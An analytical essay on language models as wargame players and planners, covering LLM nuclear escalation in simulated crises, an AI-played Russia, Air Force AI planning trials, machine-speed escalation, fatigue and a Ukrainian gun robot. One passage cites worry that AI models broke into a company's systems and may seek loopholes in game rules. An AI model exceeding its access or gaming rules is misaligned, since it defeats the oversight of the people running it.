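Payne ran 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played each other and copies of themselves. He reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games and threats of strategic nuclear strikes in 76%. The one game without tactical nuclear use was between two copies of GPT-5.2. It ran for 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling, although one side was slowly losing territory.

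The 95% may include games in which nobody fired a nuclear weapon. Payne counts actions numbered 450 or higher as tactical use, but a strategic nuclear threat is 850 and a "final nuclear warning" is 950. If he counted every game that reached 450, a game with a threat at 850 and no explosion would count as nuclear use. Claude, which often climbed to 850, explained one such choice as "staying below actual nuclear use". King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), describes the 95% as threats. Payne's summary figures don't separate threats from use, so anyone quoting the number should first check the game records, which he has published.

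The figure also counts games, not decisions. Jensen and colleagues found that every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers about escalation. But an average game of Payne's included about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it. This difference in counting therefore explains only part of the gap between the two studies.

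Payne's rules probably explain some of the rest. The side that escalates further generally gains territory, which decides the winner, and no victory condition rewards avoiding a war. Both sides see the results of earlier turns, so a model could learn this as it played. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when losing. This surprises Payne, but under these rules a concession usually gives the opponent territory and brings nothing in return, so a human player who had worked out the scoring might not have conceded either.

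GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. Without one, it lost all four of its games against the other models, and its highest action was typically nuclear posturing, at 175. With a deadline, it won six games out of eight, and its typical peak rose to 900. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which may have contributed to the change. Still, a planner who had tested GPT-5.2 only without a deadline would have badly misjudged it.

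One of the deadline games also shows how much chance events built in by the designer can affect the outcome. GPT-5.2 had been restrained against Gemini for 18 turns. On the last turn, it chose a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". Gemini had predicted a conventional attack. The accident rule turned the strikes into strategic nuclear war. Two of the tournament's three strategic nuclear wars came from such accidents, and Gemini chose the third deliberately.

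Each model kept its own style whichever country it led. Payne offers this as evidence that the Cold War setting did not determine the results. It is a problem for a planner who wants to face Premier Beta, because the opponent seems to have acted like Claude or Gemini rather than like Premier Beta. Lamparth and colleagues' results with simulated pacifists and sociopaths suggest the same problem.

The name of the country a model advises can affect its answers more than an assigned personality. In Jensen and colleagues' tests, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, and in about 10% when advising the United States in the same situations. Some of the difference between countries may reflect real doctrine. In a small sample the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

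### A simulated Russia in the Arctic

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a wargame run by George Mason University's National Security Institute in November 2025, in which 15 defence attachés and senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries faced ChatGPT 4.0 as Russia. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform with a naval escort had anchored in Norway's exclusive economic zone near Svalbard. The game had five turns, which Wolfe describes in one place as covering about 24 hours in total and in another as about 24 hours each.

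The institute's prompt gave numerical weights to Russian institutions, the largest to Putin's regime. The institute instructed the model to weigh Russia's priorities against an escalation penalty, which averaged the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. Events could change the weights. For example, the Ministry of Defence's weight rose by 0.1 if NATO used force. The model wrote a single national decision each turn, and a gamemaster checked it only for obvious errors.

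When Norway tried to board the platform, the simulated Russia sent armed coast guard vessels to block the approach and protested to the UN Security Council. It also banned exports of Arctic crude oil, released staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression, and began deniable underwater operations. The response split the attachés between those who wanted to keep up the pressure and those who feared losing the public argument. The attachés recognised the mixture of legal claims, ambiguity and limited force as Russian.

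Specialists on Russia who reviewed the game found the model too rational. It never made a nuclear threat or acted disproportionately. One specialist remarked that the Kremlin is not always described as logical and measured. Wolfe says this was probably because the penalty encouraged caution and off-the-shelf models tend towards reasonable, consensus-style answers. The prompt also omitted Putin's temperament and Russia's military intelligence agency.

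The model also made factual mistakes. It offered Poland better terms on Russian liquefied natural gas, which Russia doesn't sell to Poland. It also claimed a "Scientific Safety Zone" under a 1974 maritime safety convention, until the Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention doesn't provide for such zones.

The claim that the model behaved plausibly rests on the opinions of the attachés and reviewers. No human team played Russia in a parallel game, so it is hard to tell whether the model created better or worse dilemmas than a few experienced officers would have.

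NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Stavanger, Norway, tested language models in the same month, paying more attention to whether they could follow the rules. Its experiment, Frontlines of Rasputitsa, began with a game that AI played entirely by itself. The Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes the result as having "strong narrative coherence but critical procedural failures". In the second phase, the AI helped human players and was good at teaching the rules but weaker at carrying them out accurately. In the third, it improved significantly when given the rules in a more structured format. The Centre gives no figures and doesn't list the failures, but a control team would find such errors hard to spot, because the account of a battle can be convincing even when checking each move against the rules would show that it could not have happened that way.

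### Why the models escalate

One explanation is the models' training text. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that the classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats, commitment and resolve. Much less has been published on how to end a nuclear war after limited use, or how to accept defeat when the alternative is general nuclear war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on others believing them, while the doubts officials express in private rarely reach the training data. A model trained on this material would have learned from many examples of coercion and far fewer of backing down.

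Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford, who worked on both of the 2024 experiments, has said that "the AI is always playing Curtis LeMay", a famously aggressive American Cold War general. The Decoder reports that her team also suspects the training data, but she says they don't really know the cause.

Some indirect evidence supports this explanation. Jensen and colleagues cite work by Touchent, who found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese than in English. Japanese writing about nuclear weapons may well differ from English writing on the subject, though switching languages could also affect a model in other ways.

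Payne also suggests an explanation based on a later stage of training, which rewards a model for answers people rate highly. He mainly applies it to GPT-5.2's restraint, which he thinks a deadline could override, though Panda and Reddie present it as his explanation for escalation.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) suspect that the game itself leads AI players to escalate. The two researchers, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, simulated a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with AI players. At first the players set their own aims and wrote their moves freely, and they carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. Finally, the researchers told Red to resolve the dispute on its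 own terms, and the result was nuclear war.

The experiments so far line up fairly well with what each game asked of its players:

| Experiment | What the game asked for or rewarded | How the model chose | Nuclear outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | Territory, which generally goes to the side that escalates further | Menu of 30 actions | 95% of games reported as tactical use |
| Wolfe | Russian priorities, with a penalty for escalation | Free text | No nuclear threats |
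| League and Dawson, first two cases | Aims that the players set themselves | Free text | Demonstrations in the first case, no use in either |
| League and Dawson, third case | For Red, settling the dispute on its own terms | Free text | Nuclear use |
| Jensen and colleagues | One recommendation, with no score | Menu of five actions | Use in under 2% of answers |

The pattern favours League and Dawson's view, but these experiments also differ in their models, scenarios and length. League and Dawson had only a few runs of each case, and they say that these can't settle the matter. If their game led to nuclear use half the time whatever Red's instructions were, three runs in a row would still be peaceful by chance one time in eight. They also made two changes from Payne's design, allowing free-text moves and setting no goals, and they don't know which made their early games more peaceful. Combining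 a menu of moves with self-chosen aims over several turns would help to separate the two effects, but none of the experiments in the table does this.

League and Dawson propose an experiment to test whether the game's objective or the model's training text better explains escalation. It would run one fixed version of one model through one scenario a few hundred times, varying the type of move and the source of the goals. If escalation disappeared whenever the players chose their own aims, the game's objective would be the better explanation. If it persisted in all four combinations of move type and goal source, the training text would seem more likely.

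Both explanations could be partly right. A model may have learned mostly coercive methods from its training text, and may use them only when it has something to win. That would fit GPT-5.2's change of behaviour under a deadline, since its training was the same in every game.

Other simulations have been less alarming. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes simulations in which nuclear first use tended to come when a side was about to lose a regional conventional war. The strikes were usually limited, and the simulations most often ended in stalemate, a pause or bargaining. The article also reports similar conclusions from tabletop exercises, but these come from the same analyst, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be.

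Until someone runs a larger experiment, designers should treat Red's objective as an assumption of the game, like its number of missiles, and report it with the result. Readers can learn little about Red from its use of nuclear weapons if its instructions left no other way to succeed.

### What the model stands in for

A model that plays Red could imitate a human leader, stand in for the adversary's own AI, or just produce plausible text for players to react to. Planners need different evidence for each role.

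To trust a model to play a human leader, analysts would need to know that it makes the choices that leader would make, including the unwise ones. The evidence so far is discouraging. Lamparth and colleagues' models did not reflect extreme personalities, and the Russia in Wolfe's game lacked the volatility that specialists expected. Testing models against history is unlikely to settle the question, because they were trained on accounts of it. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever the state of the simulated world. A model that does this would score well on a test of historical accuracy and still be useless for a crisis that hasn't happened yet. There has also never been a nuclear war between two nuclear powers, so there is no historical case to test a model against.

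In *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, Cohen (2026) doubts that language models will ever play as people do in matrix games, where participants propose actions and argue about whether they would work. People are influenced by grudges and friendships, forget things, and care about survival, while a model optimizes its output for its goal. Designers can imitate some of this, as Payne's software does by making memories fade but keeping betrayals vivid. But Payne chose how fast the memories fade, and nobody has shown that a real leader under pressure forgets at that rate. Panda and Reddie go further and call it a category error to treat games between models as wargames, because the purpose of a wargame is to study human judgement.

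That objection is weaker when the adversary actually uses a language model. Cohen makes an exception for when models replace people in strategic decisions. Payne doesn't expect anyone to hand nuclear weapons to a chatbot, but he says models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions, according to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026).

Planners who use a language model to play the adversary need to know which system the adversary uses and how. Picking a model from the adversary's country isn't enough. Among the eight models Jensen and colleagues tested, China's GLM chose nuclear threats or nuclear use most often, at 23%, and China's ERNIE least often, at 8%. Even the right model might behave differently with the adversary's own instructions, documents and tools. Newer versions have replaced the models Payne tested, and an adversary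 will keep updating its software too.

Planners would also need to know how people use the advice they receive. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. If Red's leaders get advice from software, a human Red team with a model as its adviser represents them more faithfully. The control team can then record how often the players follow the advice, and whether they follow it more when short of time.

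A model that only has to produce plausible text can be held to a much lower standard. It has to get its facts right, obey the rules, and make moves that give the players something worth thinking about, all of which a gamemaster can check during the game. The George Mason model made moves worth thinking about but sometimes got facts wrong. With better checking, that is enough for teaching and for exploring which Russian moves might divide the allies, but it gives no reason to think that Russia would make those moves.

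### Cheap games and unfamiliar moves

The strongest argument for using language models as players is that they can play many games quickly. League and Dawson expect them to play hundreds of games in hours, whereas human players would need months to play a few dozen. Designers can also change one instruction and keep everything else the same, which is impossible with people, who remember the last game and arrive in a different mood. League and Dawson have an interest in making this case, since they propose a large research programme that would include their own laboratory. But their point about control holds for anyone with a fixed copy of a model.

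Playing more games makes a result more precise but not more accurate. Suppose a model playing Red uses nuclear weapons in 60% of games, and the real leader would do so in 5%. A thousand games will give an estimate within about three percentage points of 60%, and ten thousand will give one within about one point, but neither brings the estimate closer to 5%. League and Dawson, who also criticise the weak statistics of human wargames, say that only a comparison with something outside the model can reveal this kind of error.

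Cohen also worries about secrecy. She points to the OpenAI models that broke into the company Hugging Face, and asks why a game's organisers should trust such a system to follow the rules or keep information confidential. Running a model on the organisers' own isolated computers would reduce the risk of a leak, but it would not stop the model from looking for loopholes in the game, so someone would still have to check its moves.

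Panda and Reddie would rather have models assist human players. A model could suggest replies that the Red team hasn't thought of, draft intelligence reports between moves, or search hundreds of pages of notes for moments when players' reasons didn't match their decisions. This would still save labour, and a person would remain responsible for every choice Red makes.

Language models are probably most useful for suggesting unfamiliar moves, because a good idea is worth examining wherever it comes from. Wolfe praises the model in the Arctic game for inventing a legal framework to justify Russia's presence, which forced the attachés to debate how to answer a false but credible-sounding claim. Wolfe also lists the model's safety zone, which had no basis in the maritime convention, as a factual error. These look like the same move. A Russian lawyer might make such a claim on purpose, but the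 model gave almost no reasons for its choices, so nobody can tell whether it did the same or got the treaty wrong. NATO's lawyers can prepare an answer either way, but an analyst would need to find a Russian official who has tried the move before citing it as an example of how Russia thinks.

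## Speed and the clock of the game

In Payne's nuclear crises, both models gave their orders at the same point in each turn, so a model gained nothing by answering in a second rather than an hour. Many wargames handle time similarly. This is a problem for anyone studying a machine opponent, because armed forces expect speed to be one of its main advantages. The US Air Force has measured part of that advantage.

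### How much faster AI tools plan

In 2025, the Air Force ran three experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Developers, mostly from private companies, built AI planning tools, and the Air Force compared the results with the work of military staff.

The task in DASH-2 was narrow. Henley, in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, describes it as choosing the best available weapon system to destroy an already identified target. Major General Robert Claude, quoted in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), said that staff using traditional methods produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. The article converts these figures into a 400-fold difference in plans per second. A commander waiting for options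 would care more about how soon the first batch arrives, which improved by a factor of 120.

Some of the AI plans would not have worked. Claude said the errors were subtle, such as failing to allow for the right kind of sensor in particular weather, and noted that the developers had only two weeks to build their tools. Henley, who writes for the Air Force, reports that the software was about as accurate as people. These statements can both be true if the staff's plans also contained mistakes. One tool's recommendations were valid 70% of the time, and Henley says a single adjustment would have raised this above 90%. The Air Force collected its own data on the staff's performance and workload, through the Air Force Research Laboratory's 711th Human Performance Wing.

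Someone also has to read the plans. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 plans for about 20 problems in an hour. An officer who spent ten seconds on each plan would need nearly 17 hours to get through one company's output. But an officer who stops at the first workable plan can keep most of the gain in speed. If each plan takes a minute to check and 70% are workable, finding one takes just under a minute and a half on average.

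In the autumn of 2025, DASH-3 set harder problems, such as rerouting aircraft after damage to their home base or protecting a disabled Navy ship. American, Canadian and British staff took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that AI tools took less than a minute and the best reached 97%.

The Air Force judged which plans were viable, but Henley doesn't say how many it judged or how the other tools scored. Comparing the best tool with typical human performance favours the machines. Suppose all seven development teams had built equally good tools, each with an 85% chance of producing a viable plan, and the Air Force judged 30 plans from each. There would still be about a three in ten chance that at least one tool scored around 97% by luck. The 97% is therefore weak evidence of how an average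 tool would perform, or how the same tool would perform on new problems.

The colonel in charge, John Ohlund, gave further reasons for caution in an interview with Breaking Defense (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*). The organisers deliberately took people outside their normal training and put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no electronic warfare experience. The people and the tools received the same 20 or so pages of background documents, but the people often forgot or misremembered them under pressure. The company behind the best tool had reworked every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use.

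The 48% may be a fair guide to how people cope with an unfamiliar crisis, which a war could easily produce, but it doesn't measure how well experienced planners do in their own field. The 97% depends on preparation that a staff might not have time for in such a crisis. Ohlund also said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

DASH-3 was also poorly suited to catching the kind of mistake Claude had described. The simulation could not fully include weather, so people entered its effects by hand as airfield closures and delays. A plan that relied on a sensor that can't see through cloud might therefore have passed.

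### Planning is only part of an attack

Suppose planning an air strike takes 16 minutes, and flying to the target and striking it take another 60. Cutting the planning to eight seconds shortens the whole attack by about a fifth, from 76 minutes to about 60. No planning tool, however fast, could save more than 16 minutes, because the aircraft would still need an hour.

Even the fifth is a high estimate, because generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the framework that Ohlund's team uses to produce a plan that forces can carry out. If every step took 16 minutes, planning would take almost three and a half hours, and speeding up one step would cut the time from first step to strike by only about 6%. The Air Force hopes to automate the other steps, but DASH-3 did not test them.

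The planning gap decides the outcome when there is enough time for the machine to plan but not for people. Missile defence is the clearest example. A radar 20 metres above the sea can detect a missile flying at five metres only once it is within about 28 kilometres. At 300 metres a second, the missile then arrives in just over 90 seconds. A 16-minute planning process is too slow, but an eight-second one leaves more than 80 seconds for shooting.

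A cyber attack has no flight time. Intruders may need months to get into a network, but their software can then destroy data before an administrator has read the first alarm. Close combat can be too fast even for the DASH tools. A drone that begins its dive 200 metres away at 25 metres a second hits in eight seconds, so a defence against it has to react without first generating a list of plans.

Fast planning can also help during a slow attack. If the target moves when the aircraft are ten minutes away, a planner that takes eight seconds can redirect them, but a staff that needs 16 minutes will finish after the aircraft arrive.

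The same ability can leave the other side less time to understand what is happening. In Vox's *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (2026), the nonproliferation scholar Stephen Herzog imagines the United States trying to hit a Chinese target with a conventionally armed intercontinental missile. The launch fails, and an AI system reassigns the target to a submarine just off the Chinese coast. China would then have seconds, instead of minutes, to work out whether it was under nuclear attack, which could be disastrous even though the American planner would gain little from the switch.

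### What a turn hides

A 24-hour move, like those in the Air Force's GE 26, contains 90 planning cycles of 16 minutes or 10,800 cycles of eight seconds, but each side gives orders only once. Red gets no more decisions than Blue, even if Red has the fastest planning software and Blue plans on paper, so a Blue victory doesn't show whether Blue could have kept up with Red.

The breaks between moves can also help the slower side by giving it more time to react than it would have in a real war. The control team often adjudicates overnight, so a human Blue team that has just been surprised can rest and discuss what happened before its next move. But the game can also leave players too little time to plan. They may have only an hour to write orders for a day of fighting, whereas a real staff would revise its plans throughout the day.

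Making the moves shorter quickly becomes impractical. If every move takes an hour to play, one day of war divided into 16-minute moves takes 90 hours. With eight-second moves, it would take 10,800 hours, or 450 days without a break.

Designers could instead give Red extra turns, but they would have to choose how many. The ratio of planning speeds, 120 to one, would be far too high for most forces. A warship at 30 knots covers only about 120 metres in eight seconds, so in nearly all of a fleet's 10,800 daily replans, hardly anything would have changed since the last one. The number of extra turns should depend on how often new information arrives and how soon forces can act on it. If designers allow too many, Red will win because of the turn rule, much as a rule about jamming can decide a game between robots.

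Standing orders are often a better solution. Before the move begins, players write down what their forces will do if certain things happen, such as which ships may fire if a missile appears and whether anyone has to approve the shot. The control team carries out these instructions without consulting the players again. Real autonomous weapons work in much the same way, because people set their limits in advance and may have no time to change them. The method depends on the control team spotting every event that should trigger an order, in the right sequence.

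### Global 21 and running-time play

In running-time play, the clock keeps going and players act when they need to. The US Naval War College combined this with ordinary moves in Global 21, a game for the commander of the Pacific Fleet that had over 700 participants and lasted nine 20-hour days. Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, in *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, call it the largest game in the college's history. Compton and Mroszczyk had earlier argued against automated adjudication, and people still adjudicated Global 21, with more help from simulations.

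A set of simulation tools called Virtual Wizard helped to work out when forces found and tracked some of the ships at sea. It needed much more detail than a fleet commander normally gives, including exact positions, course, speed, timing and the number of missiles in a salvo. The college solved this by splitting the decisions between two groups:

- Commanders and their staffs wrote orders during ordinary moves.
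- A few players on each side served as Battle Watch officers. They followed the battle minute by minute while the simulation ran and made tactical decisions within the limits of those orders.

The split gave the analysts the extra work of tracking who had made each decision, so that they didn't credit an admiral with a clever manoeuvre that a watch officer might have thought of. The game also needed more computers, technical specialists, other staff and space. The college tried using AI to search the large amount of data it produced for findings, but the tools had trouble separating important decisions from the background noise of the battle.

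Compton and colleagues warn that designers can begin to shape a game around its models. If a model takes an hour to run, designers may be tempted to fit the turns around that hour. If it accepts orders only in a fixed format, someone has to translate the players' decisions into that format, and an order that doesn't fit may get lost. A commander might want to leave a gap in a patrol line to see whether Red can be lured into it, but a model that accepts only positions and speeds can't record that purpose. Compton and colleagues recommend running-time play only where the game's aims require it.

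Studying a fast opponent is one such aim, but running-time play doesn't automatically show the effect of the opponent's speed. Global 21's Battle Watch officers were people, so they made tactical decisions at human speed. If Red had used an eight-second planner, the control team would have had to let Red act while Blue's officers were still talking. Stopping the clock for them would have hidden the difference in speed again.

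Running a game's clock faster than real time exaggerates the advantage of the machine's speed, which long turns hide. Designers have a reason to do it, because nine 20-hour days of play at real speed would cover only seven and a half days of war. Suppose they run the clock at ten times real speed. Blue's 16 minutes of planning now use up 160 minutes of the war, and Red's eight seconds use up 80 seconds, while the simulated aircraft still take 60 minutes. Fast planning, which saved a fifth of the attack time at real speed, now seems to save almost three quarters.

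### Escalation at machine speed

The best-known wargame about machine speed comes from RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020), an exploratory report that used the game as part of its study of how AI and autonomous systems could affect conventional crises and conflicts. Players controlled such systems, and the systems' speed led to inadvertent escalation in the game.

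The players also put their systems on different autonomy settings to show resolve and commitment. On a low setting, a person approves each shot, while on a high one the system fires by itself when certain conditions are met. The high setting can make a threat more believable, because an attacker can no longer hope that a nervous leader will decide against firing back.

*How AI could make wars go nuclear* illustrates this with a scenario by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, in which President Kennedy enforces the 1962 blockade of Cuba with ships programmed to fire on any Soviet vessel that tries to get through. The Soviets might have been more likely to turn back, but Kennedy would have lost the chance to stop his ships from firing on a Soviet ship that had misunderstood its orders.

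The signal also has to reach the other side. An opponent can use satellites to watch an aircraft carrier move but not to check a setting in its software, so a government would have to announce the setting, and the opponent might not believe it. A game in which the control team tells each side the other's settings would make this kind of signalling look easier than it is.

A spiral between two automated systems could begin when Red's system classifies something as an attack and fires eight seconds later. Blue's system detects the launch and fires after another eight seconds, and the exchange continues at that pace. If both governments need 16 minutes to meet and decide, the machines could exchange 120 shots first. This is a worst case, in which both systems have enough weapons and permission to keep firing. If they reacted only to hits, and each missile took four minutes to arrive, there would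 be time for about four shots. The danger therefore depends heavily on what triggers a reply, as well as on how fast the software is.

Faster retaliation often has little military value. A government whose forces can survive an attack can wait, find out what happened and still strike back. It needs speed mainly to intercept incoming weapons or move its own forces out of the way. A government that fears losing everything in the first strike has the strongest reason to automate its reply. Designers should therefore decide how well Red's forces can survive an attack before deciding how much autonomy its leaders would accept.

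RAND also concludes that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis. Its findings about crews are less clear. Crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, yet allies and enemies may not see replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones as a sign of weaker commitment. The first finding is easy to believe because an attack on a crewed ship kills people, which makes it harder for a government to ignore. The second suggests that the difference may matter less once a government has replaced its crewed systems.

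One game can show that machine speed could cause inadvertent escalation, but not how often it would. How fast the systems fired, and at what, depended on the game's rules as well as the players' settings. Without a second version in which the same systems reacted slowly, the game can't show whether the players would have escalated anyway. RAND recommends more games with other scenarios, which would help most if they varied only the machines' speed.

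### Later games

The Hoover Institution at Stanford ran a closely related crisis game, *AI Gone Awry*, from August 2023 to November 2024, according to Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas in *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024*. Participants had to decide how to use a new AI tool in a crisis between China and the United States over Taiwan. The experts whom Lamparth and colleagues compared with language models faced the same kind of crisis.

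A Vox reporter who played in a later session, in autumn 2025, describes it in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*. His group advised China's president, and a naval commander asked permission to switch on an AI system that could coordinate the defences of every Chinese ship in the region. The system had reached 95% accuracy in tests but had never been in combat. The group allowed it on condition that a person approved each shot. A few days later, the system malfunctioned anyway and killed American personnel, and the crisis moved towards war.

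An accuracy figure like 95% can be very misleading. Suppose a system examines 1,000 ships and aircraft, one of which is about to attack, and it misclassifies 5% of hostile craft and 5% of harmless ones. It will probably detect the attacker, but it will also raise about 50 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 50 will be real. The person who approves each shot therefore matters a great deal, as does the time they have to check each alarm.

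Every group in that session kept a person in the loop, however dangerous the crisis became. In the RAND game, by contrast, players used the autonomy settings to send signals. Hoover's players may have been more cautious because of the 95% figure, or because the officials and China specialists in the room had spent five more years hearing about AI failures. The two games also differ in their rules and scenarios, so we can't tell from comparing them which explanation is right.

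The accident was part of Hoover's script, so the groups' decision to require human approval did not prevent it. In the game that Lamparth and colleagues used, the script had the president choose fully automatic fire before the weapon misfired. The game is therefore a good way to study how leaders respond to an accident caused by a machine, but it provides no evidence about how likely the accident is or whether machine speed would cause it.

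A more formal experiment, CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, found less reason for alarm. In early 2023, 29 people with at least ten years' experience in national security played Green, a nuclear power defending a small ally against its rival, Purple. The organisers randomly divided them into two groups. Only one group knew how far Purple had integrated AI into its national security system, and everything else was the same. In the opening round, the players chose three responses from a list of 24, and the groups' choices showed no statistically significant difference.

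CSIS criticises earlier claims about escalation for relying on illustrative games that didn't test them. Its own experiment has a randomised comparison, which RAND's lacks, but it didn't test RAND's finding about speed. Purple followed the same script at the same speed in both groups, so the result concerns what people do when they know about an opponent's AI.

The experiment was also too small to rule out a large effect. If the groups were about equal in size, it had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 25% of one group choosing a particular response and 75% of the other, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The players discussed the crisis within their groups, so one persuasive person could have influenced many of the answers. CSIS itself reports that the group without the information made more diplomatic approaches, and that concern about Purple's unknown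 AI had a significant effect on that group's discussions.

Players in the other group worried that Purple's automated warning systems might mistake extra surveillance flights for preparations to attack. CSIS thinks this is unlikely, because wars are rare and software trained on past behaviour would usually predict something more ordinary. That argument is reasonable for a system that forecasts wars, but less reassuring for a ship's defence system, which has to decide within seconds whether an approaching aircraft is hostile.

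Participants in a tabletop exercise by Hoover and another think tank, the Center for a New American Security, concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety rules for drones and uncrewed vessels even if China rejects or breaks them (Breaking Defense, 2024). If one side keeps its machines at a distance and makes their behaviour predictable, the other side's software has fewer chances to misread them.

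A real incident in the spring of 2026 suggests that designers should also look beyond automatic weapons. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, relays a CNN report that an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report about a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The intelligence report wrongly indicated that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the US military quickly prepared to intercept it by force, even though people were supervising throughout and no weapon fired by itself.

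A control team could easily build such an incident into a game. It could give Blue a convincing but false AI-written report and record how long the players take to ask where the information came from. Repeating the game with different deadlines would show whether time pressure makes them less likely to check.

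## Endurance, losses and the physical limits of machines

An overnight break in a wargame gives a surprised Blue team time to think and sleep. Real commanders may get little sleep in a war, and a machine opponent needs none. But machines run out of power and ammunition, and they lose signal. A game that leaves out human fatigue or these machine limits will give a wrong estimate of how long each side can keep fighting.

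### How people wear out

Lost sleep impairs attention before it slows decisions. *Sleep deprivation alters choice strategy without altering uncertainty or loss aversion preferences* tested the same people rested and after total sleep deprivation. Among the 18 with results on a simple vigilance test, the typical reaction time rose from 243 to 301 milliseconds after sleep deprivation. Average lapses of attention rose from 0.6 to 7.7, though people differed widely. Participants took no longer than usual to make choices about money. A tired staff may therefore issue orders on time but miss a report that should have changed them.

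A tired commander may make worse choices. *Fear/Anxiety and Sleep Deprivation Combine to Predict Courage* cites a review in which 25 of 32 studies linked sleep loss to riskier decisions. The tasks included pumping up a virtual balloon for a reward, so the count doesn't show how much more risk a commander would take with a brigade when tired.

Military laboratories have found that people can't sustain performance on less than five hours' sleep a night, according to *Sleep in the United States Military*. After three days of less than six hours' sleep, countermeasures against tiredness stop working. Ordinary deployments come close to that limit. US Navy personnel in Afghanistan reported sleeping an average of 5.9 hours a day and needing 6.8 to feel rested, according to *Sleep and PTSD in the Military Forces*.

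Performance falls further under harder conditions. *Acute caffeine supplementation as a nutrition-based strategy* reports that 72 hours of severe sleep loss during the US Navy SEALs' "Hell Week" markedly reduced trainees' shooting accuracy, and that caffeine improved their vigilance and reaction time. *Sleep and Military Members* cites a study in which military participants were no longer effective after four days without sleep. A nap afterwards only partly restores decision-making, as the title of *Short sleep recovery partially restores decision-making alterations induced by total sleep deprivation* indicates.

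Armed forces deal with fatigue by rotating people. A post that someone has to watch day and night needs at least three people on eight-hour shifts, and more to cover illness and casualties.

Fighter pilots face another limit, which rest can't remove. A hard turn can subject a pilot's body to several times normal gravity, or several G, which drains blood from the head. *Combined effect of heart rate responses and the anti-G straining manoeuvre effectiveness* reports that people who are not tensing their muscles tolerate 4.5 to 6 G on average, and that about 10 to 20% of military aircrew have lost consciousness from G-force in flight. According to *Physical Condition Does Not Affect Gravity-Induced Loss of Consciousness*, a pilot who loses consciousness may make no purposeful movement for at least 30 seconds, even if the force stops at once. A jet flying at 250 metres a second would travel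 7.5 kilometres in that time.

Pilots use suits and breathing techniques to tolerate higher G-forces. Even so, *A century of anti-G straining maneuvers* reports that the pilot, not the airframe, limits the next generation of jets to about 9 G. At 250 metres a second, a level 9 G turn has a radius of about 710 metres. At the same speed, an uncrewed jet built for 12 G could turn with a radius of about 530 metres, a quarter smaller. That would help in a close turning fight, but it wouldn't give the jet more fuel or missiles.

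### A robot that held a position for 45 days

The most widely reported case of machine endurance in combat comes from Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps, which says that a single Droid TW 12.7, a small remote-controlled vehicle with a heavy machine gun, held a front-line position for 45 days in 2025.

The claim comes from the people who operated the robot, though many outlets have repeated it. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat robot equipped with Browning 12.7 mm heavy machine gun* took it from an interview that the company's commander, Mykola Zinkevych, gave to the robot's manufacturer. *Our terminator* (2025), published by the Ukrainian military's news outlet ArmyInform, relied on a video from the corps.

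The accounts also disagree. Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026) places the robot at one key intersection in the summer. LBC's *Ukraine deploys robotic machine gunner that held back Russian troops for weeks* describes it moving between several positions in poor weather. According to Antena 3's *Soldații ruși, ținuți șase săptămâni la distanță de o ”armă secretă*, the company that operated the robot was formed in September 2025, so a summer mission would predate the company.

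Kirichenko (2026) reports in *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* that the robot left its post every 48 hours for maintenance and reloading. Antena 3 says that each service took about four hours. Servicing therefore took up nearly four of the 45 days, not counting travel. Zinkevych said that only the robot was present at the position, so during those hours the post was either empty or covered by something else.

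According to Antena 3, the robot replaced three to six soldiers. But it needed an operator about 10 kilometres away, aerial drones to spot the enemy, and a service team a few kilometres behind the front. Keeping an operator ready to fire at all hours would take three people on eight-hour shifts. The robot did more to protect people than to reduce how many were needed, because its crew worked much further from Russian rifles. They still needed sleep, and they are hard to replace. An official told Washington Technology that ground robots are much harder to operate than aerial drones, and that a drone pilot can't simply switch to one.

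Zinkevych also said that the Russians never realized they were facing a robot and never hit it. If he is right, the case shows that the hardware can last for weeks with regular servicing, but not how long it would survive once an enemy knew what to look for. It also provides little evidence about machine opponents, since a person controlled the gun.

### Power, ammunition and replacements

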